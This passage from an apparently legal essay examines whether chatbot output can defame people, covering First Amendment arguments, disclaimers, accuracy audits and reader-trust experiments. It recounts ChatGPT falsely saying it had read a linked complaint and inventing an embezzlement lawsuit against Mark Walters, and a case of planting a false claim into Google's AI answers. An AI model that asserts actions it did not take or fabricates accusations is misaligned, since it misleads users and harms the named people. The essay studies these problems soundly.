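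The company could also take out the magnets and keep the advertising. The ball would be worthless as evidence, but a new customer wouldn't know that, and a false "Yes" could still keep an applicant from getting a job. So people can reasonably take an answer as a statement of fact either because the source is usually right or because the seller presents it as a source of facts. A chatbot often meets both conditions, while an ordinary Magic 8 Ball meets neither. However, chatbots are least accurate about the little-known people they could hurt most.

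### Whether the output is speech at all

Atkinson and colleagues also support a more radical version of the argument, that a chatbot's output isn't speech. Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), argues that when ChatGPT produces text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. The software has no constitutional rights. Its developers didn't choose the message and couldn't have predicted it, so the output is no more their speech than a child's remarks are her parents' speech. Nor is it the users' speech, since they ask questions to get something other than their own thoughts. Salib wants to leave room for AI safety laws, but accepts that the First Amendment still gives weaker protection to people's interest in reading the output and using it as a tool.

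Volokh replies that companies do guide chatbot output through their choice of training data and human feedback, much as a publisher sets a newspaper's editorial direction. He puts more weight on readers' rights. Americans have a right to read Aristotle and foreign propaganda, although dead authors have no constitutional rights and foreign governments may not either. He argues that people can likewise have a right to receive chatbot output even if no speaker has a right to produce it.

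This dispute came before a federal judge in Florida in Garcia v. Character Technologies, in which a mother blamed the company's chatbot for the death of her 14-year-old son. The company called the output "expressive content" and argued that the lawsuit would violate its users' rights, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports. According to Courthouse News, she wrote that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech".

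This ruling is easy to overstate. Conway said only that she wasn't prepared to treat the output as speech "at this stage", and she let the company assert its users' right to receive it, according to a news report republished by the Free Speech Center. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free-speech group FIRE, calls her First Amendment analysis "cursory", and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that she got it wrong. The case has since settled, according to *When Chatbots Talk*, from the Substack newsletter midwesterncitizen. It was also not a libel case, and nobody had to decide whether the chatbot had stated any facts.

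A company can in principle claim that its output is protected speech while denying that it states any facts. Penthouse and Hustler did so and won, because the First Amendment protects fantasy and parody. But both had published material that readers could recognise as untrue, and a company would have to show the same about a sober answer to a factual query. Its position looks harder to defend if it also relies on its users' right to receive information, since it would then be telling one court that the answers inform people and another that they don't.

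Denying that the output is speech could be even riskier for a libel defendant. As the U.S. Supreme Court noted in Milkovich, the common law allowed people to sue over damaging opinions as well as damaging facts, subject to a defence of fair comment. The protection for words that nobody could reasonably take as stating facts comes partly from the First Amendment, as does the requirement that public figures prove actual malice. A company that persuaded a court that its chatbot doesn't produce speech might therefore lose both protections. State law could still protect it, since California, for example, defines defamation as a false statement of fact. But the random-tile argument depends on the rule that only statements of fact can be defamatory, and denying that the output is speech weakens that rule's constitutional basis.

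## What companies say about their systems, and how often the systems are wrong

Volokh's reply to the random-tile argument relies on how OpenAI marketed ChatGPT in 2023. AI companies still promote their systems as sources of answers, often on the same page as a warning about them. OpenAI's *Responsible and safe use of AI*, a guide for ChatGPT users, lists "answering questions" among the tasks the company's models help with, and soon adds that they sometimes produce incorrect information. The Guardian's *‘Dangerous and alarming’* reports that Google has described AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, as "helpful" and "reliable". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) describes the company as working to build "reliable" AI systems, and later tells users not to rely on any output without confirming it independently.

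These statements don't contradict each other. A publisher can sell a guidebook as reliable and still advise readers to check the opening hours.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that people have "a very high degree of trust in ChatGPT" even though it hallucinates. NDTV reported that he also said it should be technology "you don't trust that much".

### The wording of the warnings

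OpenAI comes closest to the random-tile argument in its *Terms of Use* (2026), where it tells users that output may "in some situations" fail to reflect real people, places or facts accurately because of "the probabilistic nature of machine learning". That description would not fit tiles drawn at random from a bag. Users also agree not to rely on output as "a sole source of truth or factual information", which still allows them to use it as one source among several. OpenAI is blunter in its privacy policy, where it tells users not to rely on "the factual accuracy of output", according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms.

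Anthropic warns consumers that outputs may be wrong even if they seem accurate "because of their level of detail or specificity". That warning fits R.R.'s guilty plea, which came with a date and a charge. Anthropic's business terms require customers to tell their users not to rely on "factual assertions in Outputs" without checking them. That phrase would be awkward for a lawyer arguing that the outputs contain no factual assertions, but it wouldn't decide the case, since few readers see those terms.

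OpenAI also forbids customers to use output about a person to make important decisions about them, such as whether to hire them. An employer who rejected a job applicant because of ChatGPT's answer would break the contract, and OpenAI could blame the employer for the harm. But the ban has a purpose only if employers might otherwise believe the answers.

Microsoft's terms describe its assistant Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only", according to TechDaily's *AI Companies Warn Users Not to Rely on AI Outputs*. Volokh thought that labeling a product as a toy in this way might help a company, but that the label would matter less if people still used Copilot to look things up.

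### Where users see them

Someone reading an answer about R.R. doesn't have the terms of use in front of them. OpenAI gives some of its best advice on a separate help page, *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, which recommends using ChatGPT as "a first draft, not a final source". The page also advises users to use ChatGPT's search and research tools when accuracy matters, and to open the links. Users who don't click anything usually see a short notice near the prompt box, like the one Google wrote for Bard.

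Google puts a notice in small print below its AI Overviews: "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses." The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, quotes the notice.

In February 2026 The Guardian reported that people who searched Google for medical advice first saw an AI Overview with no warning. Only if they clicked "Show more" and read to the end of the longer answer did Google tell them, in smaller and lighter type, that the text was "for informational purposes only", that they should consult a professional and that "AI responses may include mistakes". Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reprints the investigation. Google replied that the summaries themselves often recommend seeing a doctor, but that advice doesn't tell readers that the summary may be wrong.

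### The decline of medical disclaimers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) drew the same distinction in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* when they looked for warnings inside the answers. They counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, but not suggestions to see a doctor.

In spring 2025 they put 500 health questions, collected from common internet searches, to 17 models that companies had released between 2022 and 2025. They asked each question three times. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell with each year of release:

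| Models released in | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication. By 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers.

Sharma and colleagues also showed models 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin conditions. They report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models, but the second figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave disclaimers for 68.8% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images. A simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%, so disclaimers on images probably did decline, but much less than reported.

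The researchers used the models through the developer interface (API), so they would have missed any notice that an app displays beside the answer. They also didn't ask about people's criminal records. Still, the answers to health questions had almost stopped including warnings. Among the image models, those that diagnosed more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). If that pattern holds elsewhere, readers will have two reasons to believe an answer as systems improve, because the systems will be right more often and warn them less.

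### Audits of news answers

NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly asks ten chatbots about false claims in the news. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of questions they didn't answer fell from 31% to zero, and the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

The largest audit by journalists is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45%. Significant sourcing problems, which include missing links and links to pages that don't support the claim, were the most common and affected 31% of answers.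 Significant accuracy problems affected 20%.

The 45% figure is therefore not an error rate, although people sometimes quote it as one. Gemini raised the figure, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. Each of the four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of its answers. The broadcasters had also told the assistants to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible, which may have made sourcing harder.

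In late May, Copilot told a Dutch broadcaster that Francis was the current pope and that he had died on April 21. Other errors were more like the answer about R.R. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations, and Perplexity made up quotations from a trade union and a city council in an answer about a strike. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared the man convicted of the murder, but the police had reopened it during his appeal. The BBC's reviewer called this "materially unfair to Merseyside Police".

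The broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, so they aren't neutral judges. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the results in July 2026, in a call for "enforceable accountability" from AI companies. But the broadcasters published examples that anyone can check, and reported progress. Among the answers the BBC evaluated, the share with significant problems of any kind fell from 51% to 37% in about six months.

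Newer audits use different methods, so their figures don't form a trend. For Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, a company that evaluates AI systems collected 12,542 answers from four chatbots in 2026. AI judges marked them, after the company had tuned the judges until they agreed with a panel of human experts 86% of the time. About 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error, with a wide range:

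| Chatbot | Answers with a factual error |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9% |
| Gemini | 25% |
| Claude | 41% |
| Grok | 43% |

A single wrong date or share price was enough for an answer to count as having an error, so many of these answers were mostly right. But a small error can still link something to the wrong person, as when Claude attributed two quotations by the politician Adelita Grijalva to Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier. ChatGPT said it wouldn't call anyone legally corrupt without a conviction, then offered an "evidence-based shortlist" of corrupt politicians with a named person at the top. A reader is unlikely to take a list described as "evidence-based" for random words.

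The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), which covers 22 of the questions, Full Fact reports that the chatbots answered many of them reliably but sometimes gave outdated facts, left out caveats or changed their answers from day to day.

The most favourable result comes from an August 2026 test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard. They put 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had shelled. Every chatbot caught the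 false premise, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

### Google's AI Overviews

The best-known accuracy figure for those summaries, about 91%, comes from Oumi, an AI start-up that tested them for The New York Times. Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches using questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers. It ran them in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%.

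Oumi also checked whether the linked pages fully supported each correct answer. In October they didn't for 37% of the correct answers, and in February for 56%. Combining the two measures gives this for every 100 searches:

| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the links fully support it | 54 | 40 |
| Right, but the links don't fully support it | 31 | 51 |
| Wrong | 15 | 9 |

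AI Overviews had become more accurate but harder to check. A reader who followed the small print and opened the links would have confirmed only 40 of the 100 answers. This weakens the defence that users can check answers for themselves, at least if they rely on the links Google provides.

Google said that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't reflect what people search for. Both objections are fair. Oumi also used AI to mark the answers, and that AI can make mistakes. Ordinary searches could be easier or harder than the test questions, so 91% is a rough guide to the accuracy users get.

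Even so, a source that is right 91% of the time is far more reliable than a Ouija board. If errors are independent, a user has about an even chance of getting seven right answers in a row (0.91⁷ ≈ 0.52). A user who does has good reason to believe the eighth answer, despite the company's disclaimers.

The same error rate produces an enormous number of false statements. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, starts from Google's 5 trillion searches a year and assumes that half of them show an overview. With 9% wrong, that makes about 616 million wrong answers a day. Most would concern things like the opening date of Bob Marley's museum, which an overview got wrong by a year, and would hurt nobody. But if only one in a million falsely accused a named person of a crime, Google would publish about 600 such accusations a day. (The one in a million is invented.)

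Other people can also plant false claims. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post claiming that he had won a hot-dog-eating championship, which he had made up. A day later, an AI answer from Google ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited his victory. Someone with a grudge could presumably try to plant a false accusation the same way. Google says its systems block most spam and that most such examples involve searches nobody would really make. But a search for an obscure person's name may be just as unusual, and there may be few other pages to contradict the planted one.

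### What an average leaves out

An average can hide large differences between questions. The EBU's reviewers found significant problems other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar.

AI Overviews could be much less accurate on questions about private people with little effect on its overall accuracy. Suppose these questions make up 1% of all searches. If accuracy on them fell from 90% to 30%, overall accuracy would fall only from 91% to 90.4%. That change would be hard to detect with Oumi's test, and impossible if SimpleQA contained no such questions.

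Measuring accuracy on private people would take a different kind of audit. Testers could recruit volunteers, obtain their court records with permission and ask each system whether the volunteers have convictions. The most important result for defamation would be the number of volunteers with clean records about whom the systems generate accusations.

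## Experiments and surveys on how people read chatbot answers

An employer asks a chatbot about a job applicant and reads that she has a fraud conviction. He may understand the sentence as a claim about her, believe it to some degree, turn her down because of it, and tell a pollster the next day that he doesn't trust AI. The reasonable-reader test concerns how he understands the sentence. Researchers have mostly measured the other three responses: belief, reliance (whether people act on an answer) and stated trust. Their results are still useful evidence about the claim that no reasonable reader takes a chatbot's text as stating facts.

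### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how strongly people believe chatbot answers. In their first experiment, 122 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a chatbot's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. None of them saw the probabilities the models had computed.

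The researchers used two scores. For the first, expected calibration error, they sorted the estimates into bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of estimates in bin m and N is the total. If people are 90% confident in ten answers and seven of them are right, the gap in that bin is 20 points. People's calibration error was much larger than the models' own, and on the exam questions this was mainly because people were overconfident.

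The second score, like the one Kadavath and colleagues used, is how often a right answer gets a higher estimate than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Answers | Score using the model's probabilities | Score using people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM2, exam questions | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 78% | 59% |

The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but the text conveyed very little of that information to people. Most participants also knew too little about the subjects to catch mistakes. After seeing GPT-3.5's answers to exam questions, participants answered the same questions and got 51% right, compared with 52% for the model.

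Participants' overconfidence in the models was partly a product of the study's design. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone used to better answers might reasonably have expected more. But on the multiple-choice questions, a participant who thought the chatbot picked letters at random would have given each answer about a 25% chance of being right, and people's estimates were generally above the models' actual accuracy of 50% to 55%.

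In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The long ones typically had between 64 and 115 words, the short ones had 24 to 34, and the shortest gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. An accusation of fraud may therefore be more convincing if it includes a paragraph about how the fraud worked, though nobody in these experiments read about a crime.

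### Doubt about a particular answer

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) measured reliance as well as trust. In September 2023, 404 American crowd workers answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any source they liked. One group got no help from AI. The rest saw lightly edited answers from Microsoft's Copilot, attributed to "AI system A", of which four were right and four wrong. For two of these groups, half of the answers began by expressing doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but...").

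| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer was correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI, no doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI, first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |

Seeing the AI's answer raised agreement with it by about 22 percentage points. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, the increase was about six points smaller. When it expressed doubt impersonally, the increase was about three points smaller, a difference that could be due to chance.

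The drop in accuracy came from the four questions the AI answered incorrectly. On those questions, people without AI were right 64.7% of the time, while people who saw the AI's answer with no expression of uncertainty were right 33.0% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The people shown these answers could have searched the web, but they reported doing so for only about 19% of questions, compared with 93% in the group without AI.

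First-person doubt helped, but not enough. When a wrong answer began with "I'm not sure", people gave the right answer 52.0% of the time, so nearly half still ended up with the AI's mistake. (This comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers hadn't planned in advance.)

The participants had little reason to be careful, since their own health wasn't at stake. Kim and colleagues excluded 252 of 656 responses for poor quality, and a system that is right half the time is much worse than current ones. Still, the result shows that people will follow a chatbot's answer on a subject where mistakes matter, even with internet access.

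Other experiments agree that doubt lowers reliance or belief, though they disagree about how much. *I'm Not Sure, But* mentions a study of trivia questions that was under way at the same time. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after different phrases:

| Phrase before the answer | Relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
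| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses for each phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" is probably due to chance. The gap between 4% and 88% is far too big to dismiss that way, and far bigger than any that Kim and colleagues found. Their participants read the expression of doubt at the start of a full answer with explanations and links, and the rest of the answer may have outweighed it.

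Steyvers and colleagues also tested wording, and found that readers respond sensibly to doubt when it is stated with the claim. People were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those that began "I am sure". The pattern held for both exam and trivia questions and for all three models.

### Why a general notice does less

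Because a general notice doesn't vary with the answer, it can at best lower a reader's confidence in everything.

Suppose a reader gives one answer a 90% chance of being right and another 80%, and the second is false. After reading a general notice, she cuts both estimates by a quarter, to 67.5% and 60%. If she was overconfident before, her estimates may now be better calibrated. But she still ranks the answers in the same order, so she is no better at telling which one is false. A warning in the second answer alone might lower her estimate for that answer to 40% and leave the first at 90%, so she would know which one to check.

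Steyvers and colleagues simulated the second approach with data they already had. They kept only people's estimates for answers whose wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer the model gave a low probability. These estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better than estimates based on the models' ordinary explanations. The simulation did not test new people, but it suggests that a chatbot could convey much more of the information in its probabilities.

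When a chatbot expresses doubt about some answers, people might also become warier of the others, as a general notice is meant to make them. The evidence from Kim and colleagues is mixed. On wrong answers given without any doubt, people who had seen first-person doubt elsewhere were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw any. People who had seen impersonal doubt were right 32.8% of the time, so it brought no such benefit. Frequent doubt could also have the opposite effect and make an accusation stated without it look especially solid. One participant wrote that when the AI seemed confident, "I assumed he was correct most of the time".

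Some readers also doubt that warnings reflect real uncertainty. Most participants thought the system expressed doubt because it had trouble with the question, but one thought the purpose was "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong". A fixed notice seems more likely to give that impression than a warning about a specific answer.

Companies have a commercial reason to prefer the notice to first-person expressions of doubt. People who saw first-person doubt rated their willingness to use the system at an average of 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for those who saw none.

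### How often people open the sources

The advice to double-check an answer is useful only if people follow it. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) examined what people did after a search. It covered 68,879 different Google searches made in March 2025 by 900 American adults who had agreed to let an app record their browsing. About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview.

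| What the person did next | Page with an AI Overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1% | n/a |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The figures are a little rough. Pew repeated the searches in April to see which ones produced an overview, and Google's results may have changed by then. Pew also counted only the first three sources in each overview and treated five seconds outside the browser as the end of a session.

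A bigger problem is that overviews appear more often for some kinds of search. They came up for 60% of searches that began with a question word, and people who ask a simple question may not need to click on anything. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data, controlling for the wording and length of each search and each person's habits, and still found a difference. In their model, an overview roughly halves the odds of a click on an ordinary result (e^−0.68 ≈ 0.51), with a smaller effect for longer searches.

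A field experiment that researchers described in ProMarket gives better evidence of cause and effect. In early 2026, they recruited over 1,000 people to install a browser extension, which removed the overviews for a randomly chosen part of the group. Over two weeks, showing an overview reduced clicks to outside sites by 39.8% and increased searches without any click by 34.5%.

Not clicking a link doesn't prove that a reader believed the overview. Someone who reads a museum's opening hours has no need to go further, and someone who thinks the overview is nonsense may close the page. People also clicked on nothing after most searches without an overview. But the figures weaken a company's defence that users can check the answer against its sources, because in about 99 of 100 visits nobody opened one of the sources Pew tracked. Nearly all of these readers would miss the problem Oumi found, that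 the links often don't fully support the answer.

People say they check sources much more often than this. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, 42% of people who use chatbots for news told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through to the original sources. The Reuters Institute counted people and Pew counted visits, and they covered different products, so the two figures can't be compared directly. The 42% may also be too high, because people seem to overstate how often they check. In the medical experiment, participants clicked a link for about a third of the AI's answers but reported relying on their own reading of the links for about two thirds. Kim and colleagues suggest that some had read only the titles.

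The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) also reports that 4% of all respondents always or often click through. This figure looks closer to Pew's result only because it includes the about nine in ten respondents who don't get news from chatbots.

### Distrust and use

Surveys seem to help the defence more, because many people tell pollsters that they don't trust AI:

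- In August 2025, 46% of Americans who had seen AI summaries in search results had little or no trust in them, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*. Another 53% had at least some trust, but only 6% had a lot.
- In the Reuters Institute's international survey, 20% of people trusted news from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trusted most news most of the time.
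- Just over a third of British adults trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, and almost half of those under 35 did. The BBC published this finding on the same day as the EBU's audit, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*.

Yet people keep using the systems. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February and found that six in ten read AI search summaries and about four in ten use chatbots to look for information. In *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, Guskin and Schreier (2026) report that the share who have used a chatbot rose from 33% in 2024 to 49%. In the same survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years.

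Part of the conflict arises because many of the people who distrust chatbots don't use them. In the Reuters Institute survey, 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. About a tenth of people use chatbots for news each week, and weighting the two groups accordingly (0.10 × 44 + 0.90 × 17) gives about 20%, the overall figure. The average is therefore low mainly because most people are non-users. A third of those who get news from chatbots trust them enough to ask whether a news source is reliable.

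The questions also differ, since a person can expect AI to harm society and still believe its answer about a tax deadline. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 30% of Americans said chatbots help keep them informed, and 5% said chatbots make them less informed.

Even a reader who distrusts a chatbot's answer may act on it. An employer who thinks there is only a 20% chance that a chatbot's report of a job applicant's fraud conviction is true can honestly tell a pollster that he doesn't trust chatbots. But, like the patients who avoid Volokh's Dr. Schmane, he will probably choose someone else if he loses nothing by doing so. Low trust protects people from false accusations only when the reader has something to lose by acting on them.

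### Whom people hold responsible

If readers thought of a chatbot's text as nobody's statement, they might blame nobody for its falsehoods. The closest evidence comes from a study, reported by Brewer Gillham (2024), that asked people about three scenarios in which a robot deceived someone. People accepted a lie about the outside world told to spare someone pain, but not a lie about the robot's own abilities. They usually blamed the deceptions they found unacceptable on third parties such as the developers.

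People might judge a hallucination more mildly than a planned deception, as a fault in a product, but still blame the company for it. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, based on a UK online survey about AI in the media, reports that 63% look to government and independent regulators to govern the technology, but that people still hold media brands directly responsible. That finding is about organisations like the BBC. It is a fair guess that readers think the same of OpenAI, but the finding doesn't show this.

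Researchers could also ask whether readers hold chatbots to the rules of assertion. In *The norm of assertion*, Kneer used experiments to find out when people think it is acceptable to make a claim, for instance whether the speaker has to know that it is true. Kneer (2021) studied the same question across countries in *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*. Both studies are about ordinary claims between people. A newer project, described in HERA's *NIHAI*, is comparing chatbots with human conversation partners, but its papers are still in preparation. If readers thought that ChatGPT shouldn't report a guilty plea without evidence, they would be treating its output much as they treat assertions, whether or not it has beliefs.

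### Understanding a claim and believing it

A participant who gave a chatbot's answer only a 10% chance of being right still read it as a factual claim. So even strong evidence that readers disbelieve chatbots would not show that they see no factual claims in the answers.

Even distrust of chatbots can be evidence that people read their answers as assertions. Gottfried and colleagues report that most Americans who don't use chatbots gave possible inaccuracy as one of their reasons, which suggests that they see the answers as claims that could be false.

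The experiments can't prove that people understand the answers as claims, because the researchers built that assumption into the tasks. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how likely each answer was to be correct, so participants couldn't reply that the answer wasn't the kind of text that could be correct. Kim and colleagues asked factual questions and presented the AI as a source of answers. An employer using a chatbot has no researcher telling him how to read its answers, although the product's design and advertising may have much the same effect.

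None of the experiments used an accusation against a named person. Readers might be more careful with an accusation than with a trivia answer because they know it could do harm. They might also be less able to judge it. Someone who reads that Sydney is Australia's capital may remember that it isn't, but they can't check from memory whether a stranger has a criminal record. It's hard to say which effect would be stronger.

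A court also has to decide which reading of a chatbot's answer is reasonable, and a survey can't settle that. Even if a perfect study found that 70% of readers took a chatbot's accusation as a factual claim and 30% dismissed it as noise, the 70% might be careless, or the 30% might be confused about how chatbots work. As the Maddow case showed, a judge may not look at evidence about real viewers at all. Survey results should still matter to some extent, because if nearly all careful readers understood an answer in the same way, it would be strange to call that understanding unreasonable.

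### An experiment with an accusation

Researchers could test the legal question more directly by asking people to choose between two accountants with equally good records. Everyone would read the same sentence about one of them: "Peter Hale pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2019." Chance would decide what each participant learned about its origin:

1. It comes from a newspaper.
2. It is a chatbot's answer to the question "Does Peter Hale have a criminal record?"
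3. It is the same answer, with a general accuracy notice under the prompt box.
4. It is the same answer, beginning "I'm not sure, but".
5. It is the same answer, and the participant has first read a plain explanation of how the software draws each token at random.
6. It comes from a short story.
7. Somebody formed it by drawing word tiles from a bag.

Participants would choose an accountant first, which measures reliance, because asking them beforehand whether the sentence was true would make them suspicious. They would then write, in their own words, what the text claimed about each accountant, if anything. Assessors who didn't know which group each participant was in would decide whether the participant had reported a factual accusation. "It says he's a fraudster, but I don't believe chatbots" would count as reporting one. Finally, participants would estimate the probability that Hale had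 pleaded guilty.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 40% at the usual level of significance, each group would need about

7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 385 people,

or about 2,700 in all. The sample should include people who actually hire staff or let flats, since they have reasons to look strangers up.

If the random-tile argument is right, people who read the chatbot's answer should describe it much as the tile group describes its sentence, as words that make no claim about a real person. If the accuracy notice makes people think the accusation is less likely to be true, but they still report that the answer makes an accusation, then the notice changes how much they believe the answer without changing what they take it to mean. In that case, the notice could help a company only on the question of harm, as Goldberg suggested.

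The fifth group is the most important test of the argument's unstated premise, that readers who know how the text is produced won't take it as fact. If people who have just read about random sampling still report that Hale has been accused of fraud, and hire the other accountant, the premise is false even for well-informed readers. If they disregard the sentence, the defence has merit, and researchers would next need to find out how many ordinary users know as much about how the text is produced.

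The researchers should also identify careful readers, for example by checking whether participants remember where the sentence came from, and report their answers separately. These readers are probably closer to the law's reasonable reader than the average participant is. The accountants would have to be fictional, because showing 2,700 people a false accusation against a real accountant could lead to a lawsuit.

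## American courts: Walters v. OpenAI and Starbuck v. Google

In Walters v. OpenAI, the first American libel case about a chatbot's hallucination, only one person read the false output, and he was unusually well placed to spot the error. Frederick Riehl edited AmmoLand, a gun-rights news site, and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), a gun-rights group. He had been friends with Mark Walters, a radio host, for more than a decade. When ChatGPT produced a fictitious lawsuit accusing Walters of embezzling SAF's money, Riehl already had a copy of the real lawsuit he had asked about, which concerned something else.

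### Riehl's conversation

On May 3, 2023, SAF sued Bob Ferguson, then the attorney general of Washington state, over his office's investigation of the group. Riehl received a press release with a link to the complaint, the document that sets out a plaintiff's case, and went to ChatGPT for a summary. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) goes through the chat logs:

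1. Riehl pasted in sections of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately.
2. In a new conversation, he gave only the complaint's web address. ChatGPT answered that it had no access to the internet and could not read documents.
3. He entered the address again and nothing else. This time ChatGPT answered that it had reviewed the document, and described a case about embezzlement by an unnamed SAF treasurer.
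4. He asked "can you read this" and gave the address once more. ChatGPT answered yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters.
5. He asked for the paragraph about Walters and got one, which described Walters as SAF's treasurer and chief financial officer.

Walters had never held either job, and nobody had sued him. But ChatGPT then printed the full text of a complaint, Gottlieb v. Walters, in which SAF's founder, Alan Gottlieb, accused Walters of fraud and of doctoring bank statements. Riehl looked up the case number and found it belonged to an unrelated case.

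The same software gave a good summary and a fictional one on the same day because it had different text to work from. In the first conversation, the prompt contained the complaint. In the second, it contained little more than a web address with "saf.org" and "Complaint" in it, and the model wrote the kind of complaint that such an address might lead to. The false story was plausible partly because the model drew on some true facts from its training, including in its choice of names. Gottlieb runs SAF, and Walters had a semi-official role as its spokesman, according to OpenAI.

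The next day Riehl and Walters both typed in exactly the same prompts, and ChatGPT didn't mention Walters. OpenAI called the original error a "momentary misstep". But OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2023) adds that on the second day ChatGPT described a "wholly different" lawsuit with different parties. Two attempts are weak evidence, but they suggest that chance affected who was accused more than whether ChatGPT would make up a lawsuit.

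### From "probabilistic" output to warnings

OpenAI came close to the random-tile argument in its 2023 brief. It wrote that AI-generated content is by its nature "probabilistic and not always factual", and questioned whether the output of a "probabilistic" tool "constitutes a statement at all". It also argued that it had published nothing, because under its terms of use Riehl owned the output and took responsibility for it. In OpenAI's view, ChatGPT had only helped him write a draft, which was no more a publication than a spellchecker's output is. OpenAI relied on a case in which people who had taken Georgia's bar exam sued the makers of software that had wrongly reported to the state bar that they had failed. The test-takers lost, partly because the courts held that the software's reports to the bar were not publications.

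The spellchecker is a poor comparison. It corrects sentences that the user has written, and Riehl had written nothing about embezzlement.

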